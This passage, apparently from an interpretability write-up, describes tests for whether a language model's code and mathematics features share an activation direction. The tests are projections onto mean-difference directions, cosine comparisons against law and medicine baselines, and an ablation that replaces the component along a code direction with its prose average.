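| Shared component in code where a specific feature is absent | Weaker | About the same | No clear prediction |

The frozen directions should match the covariance of the activations so that this test also controls for the activations' overall shape. The test in the third row needs several dictionary sizes and seeds, because feature splitting could strengthen the lobe and a higher L0 could weaken it.

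The last row uses raw activations. The analyst would first estimate a shared direction as the average activation for code and mathematics minus the average for prose, ideally using only tokens that occur in all three, such as digits and brackets, so that the result doesn't just reflect vocabulary. The analyst would then pick a specific feature, such as one for closing a function call, and measure the activations' component along the shared direction at code tokens with and without that feature. If the shared direction is part of the specific feature, the component should be larger when the feature is present and should grow with the feature's strength. If the shared direction belongs to a separate feature for code in general, the component should stay about the same.

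The analyst also needs to show that code and mathematics belong *together*. One way is to subtract the prose average from the code average and from the mathematics average, then compute the cosine between the two differences. If the three averages are equally far apart, this cosine is 0.5 rather than zero, because both differences contain the prose average. Other pairs of specialised texts, such as law and medicine, provide a better baseline. Code and mathematics should have a clearly higher cosine than most of these pairs.

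Finally, an intervention can test whether the network uses a shared direction. The analyst would estimate a direction from code alone and, at every token, set the component along that direction to its average value on prose. If code and mathematics share a direction that the network uses, the network's predictions should get worse on both, and more than on law or medicine. Removing a random direction with the same variance should harm predictions much less. If predictions get worse only on code, the network uses a direction for code, but the test gives no evidence that mathematics shares it.

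If the shared component is a separate general feature, the lobe still shows that the network distinguishes code and mathematics from prose, but not that the network places its specific features for code and mathematics in one region. Showing that would require the lobe to remain in the third row and the shared component to follow the specific features in the fourth.
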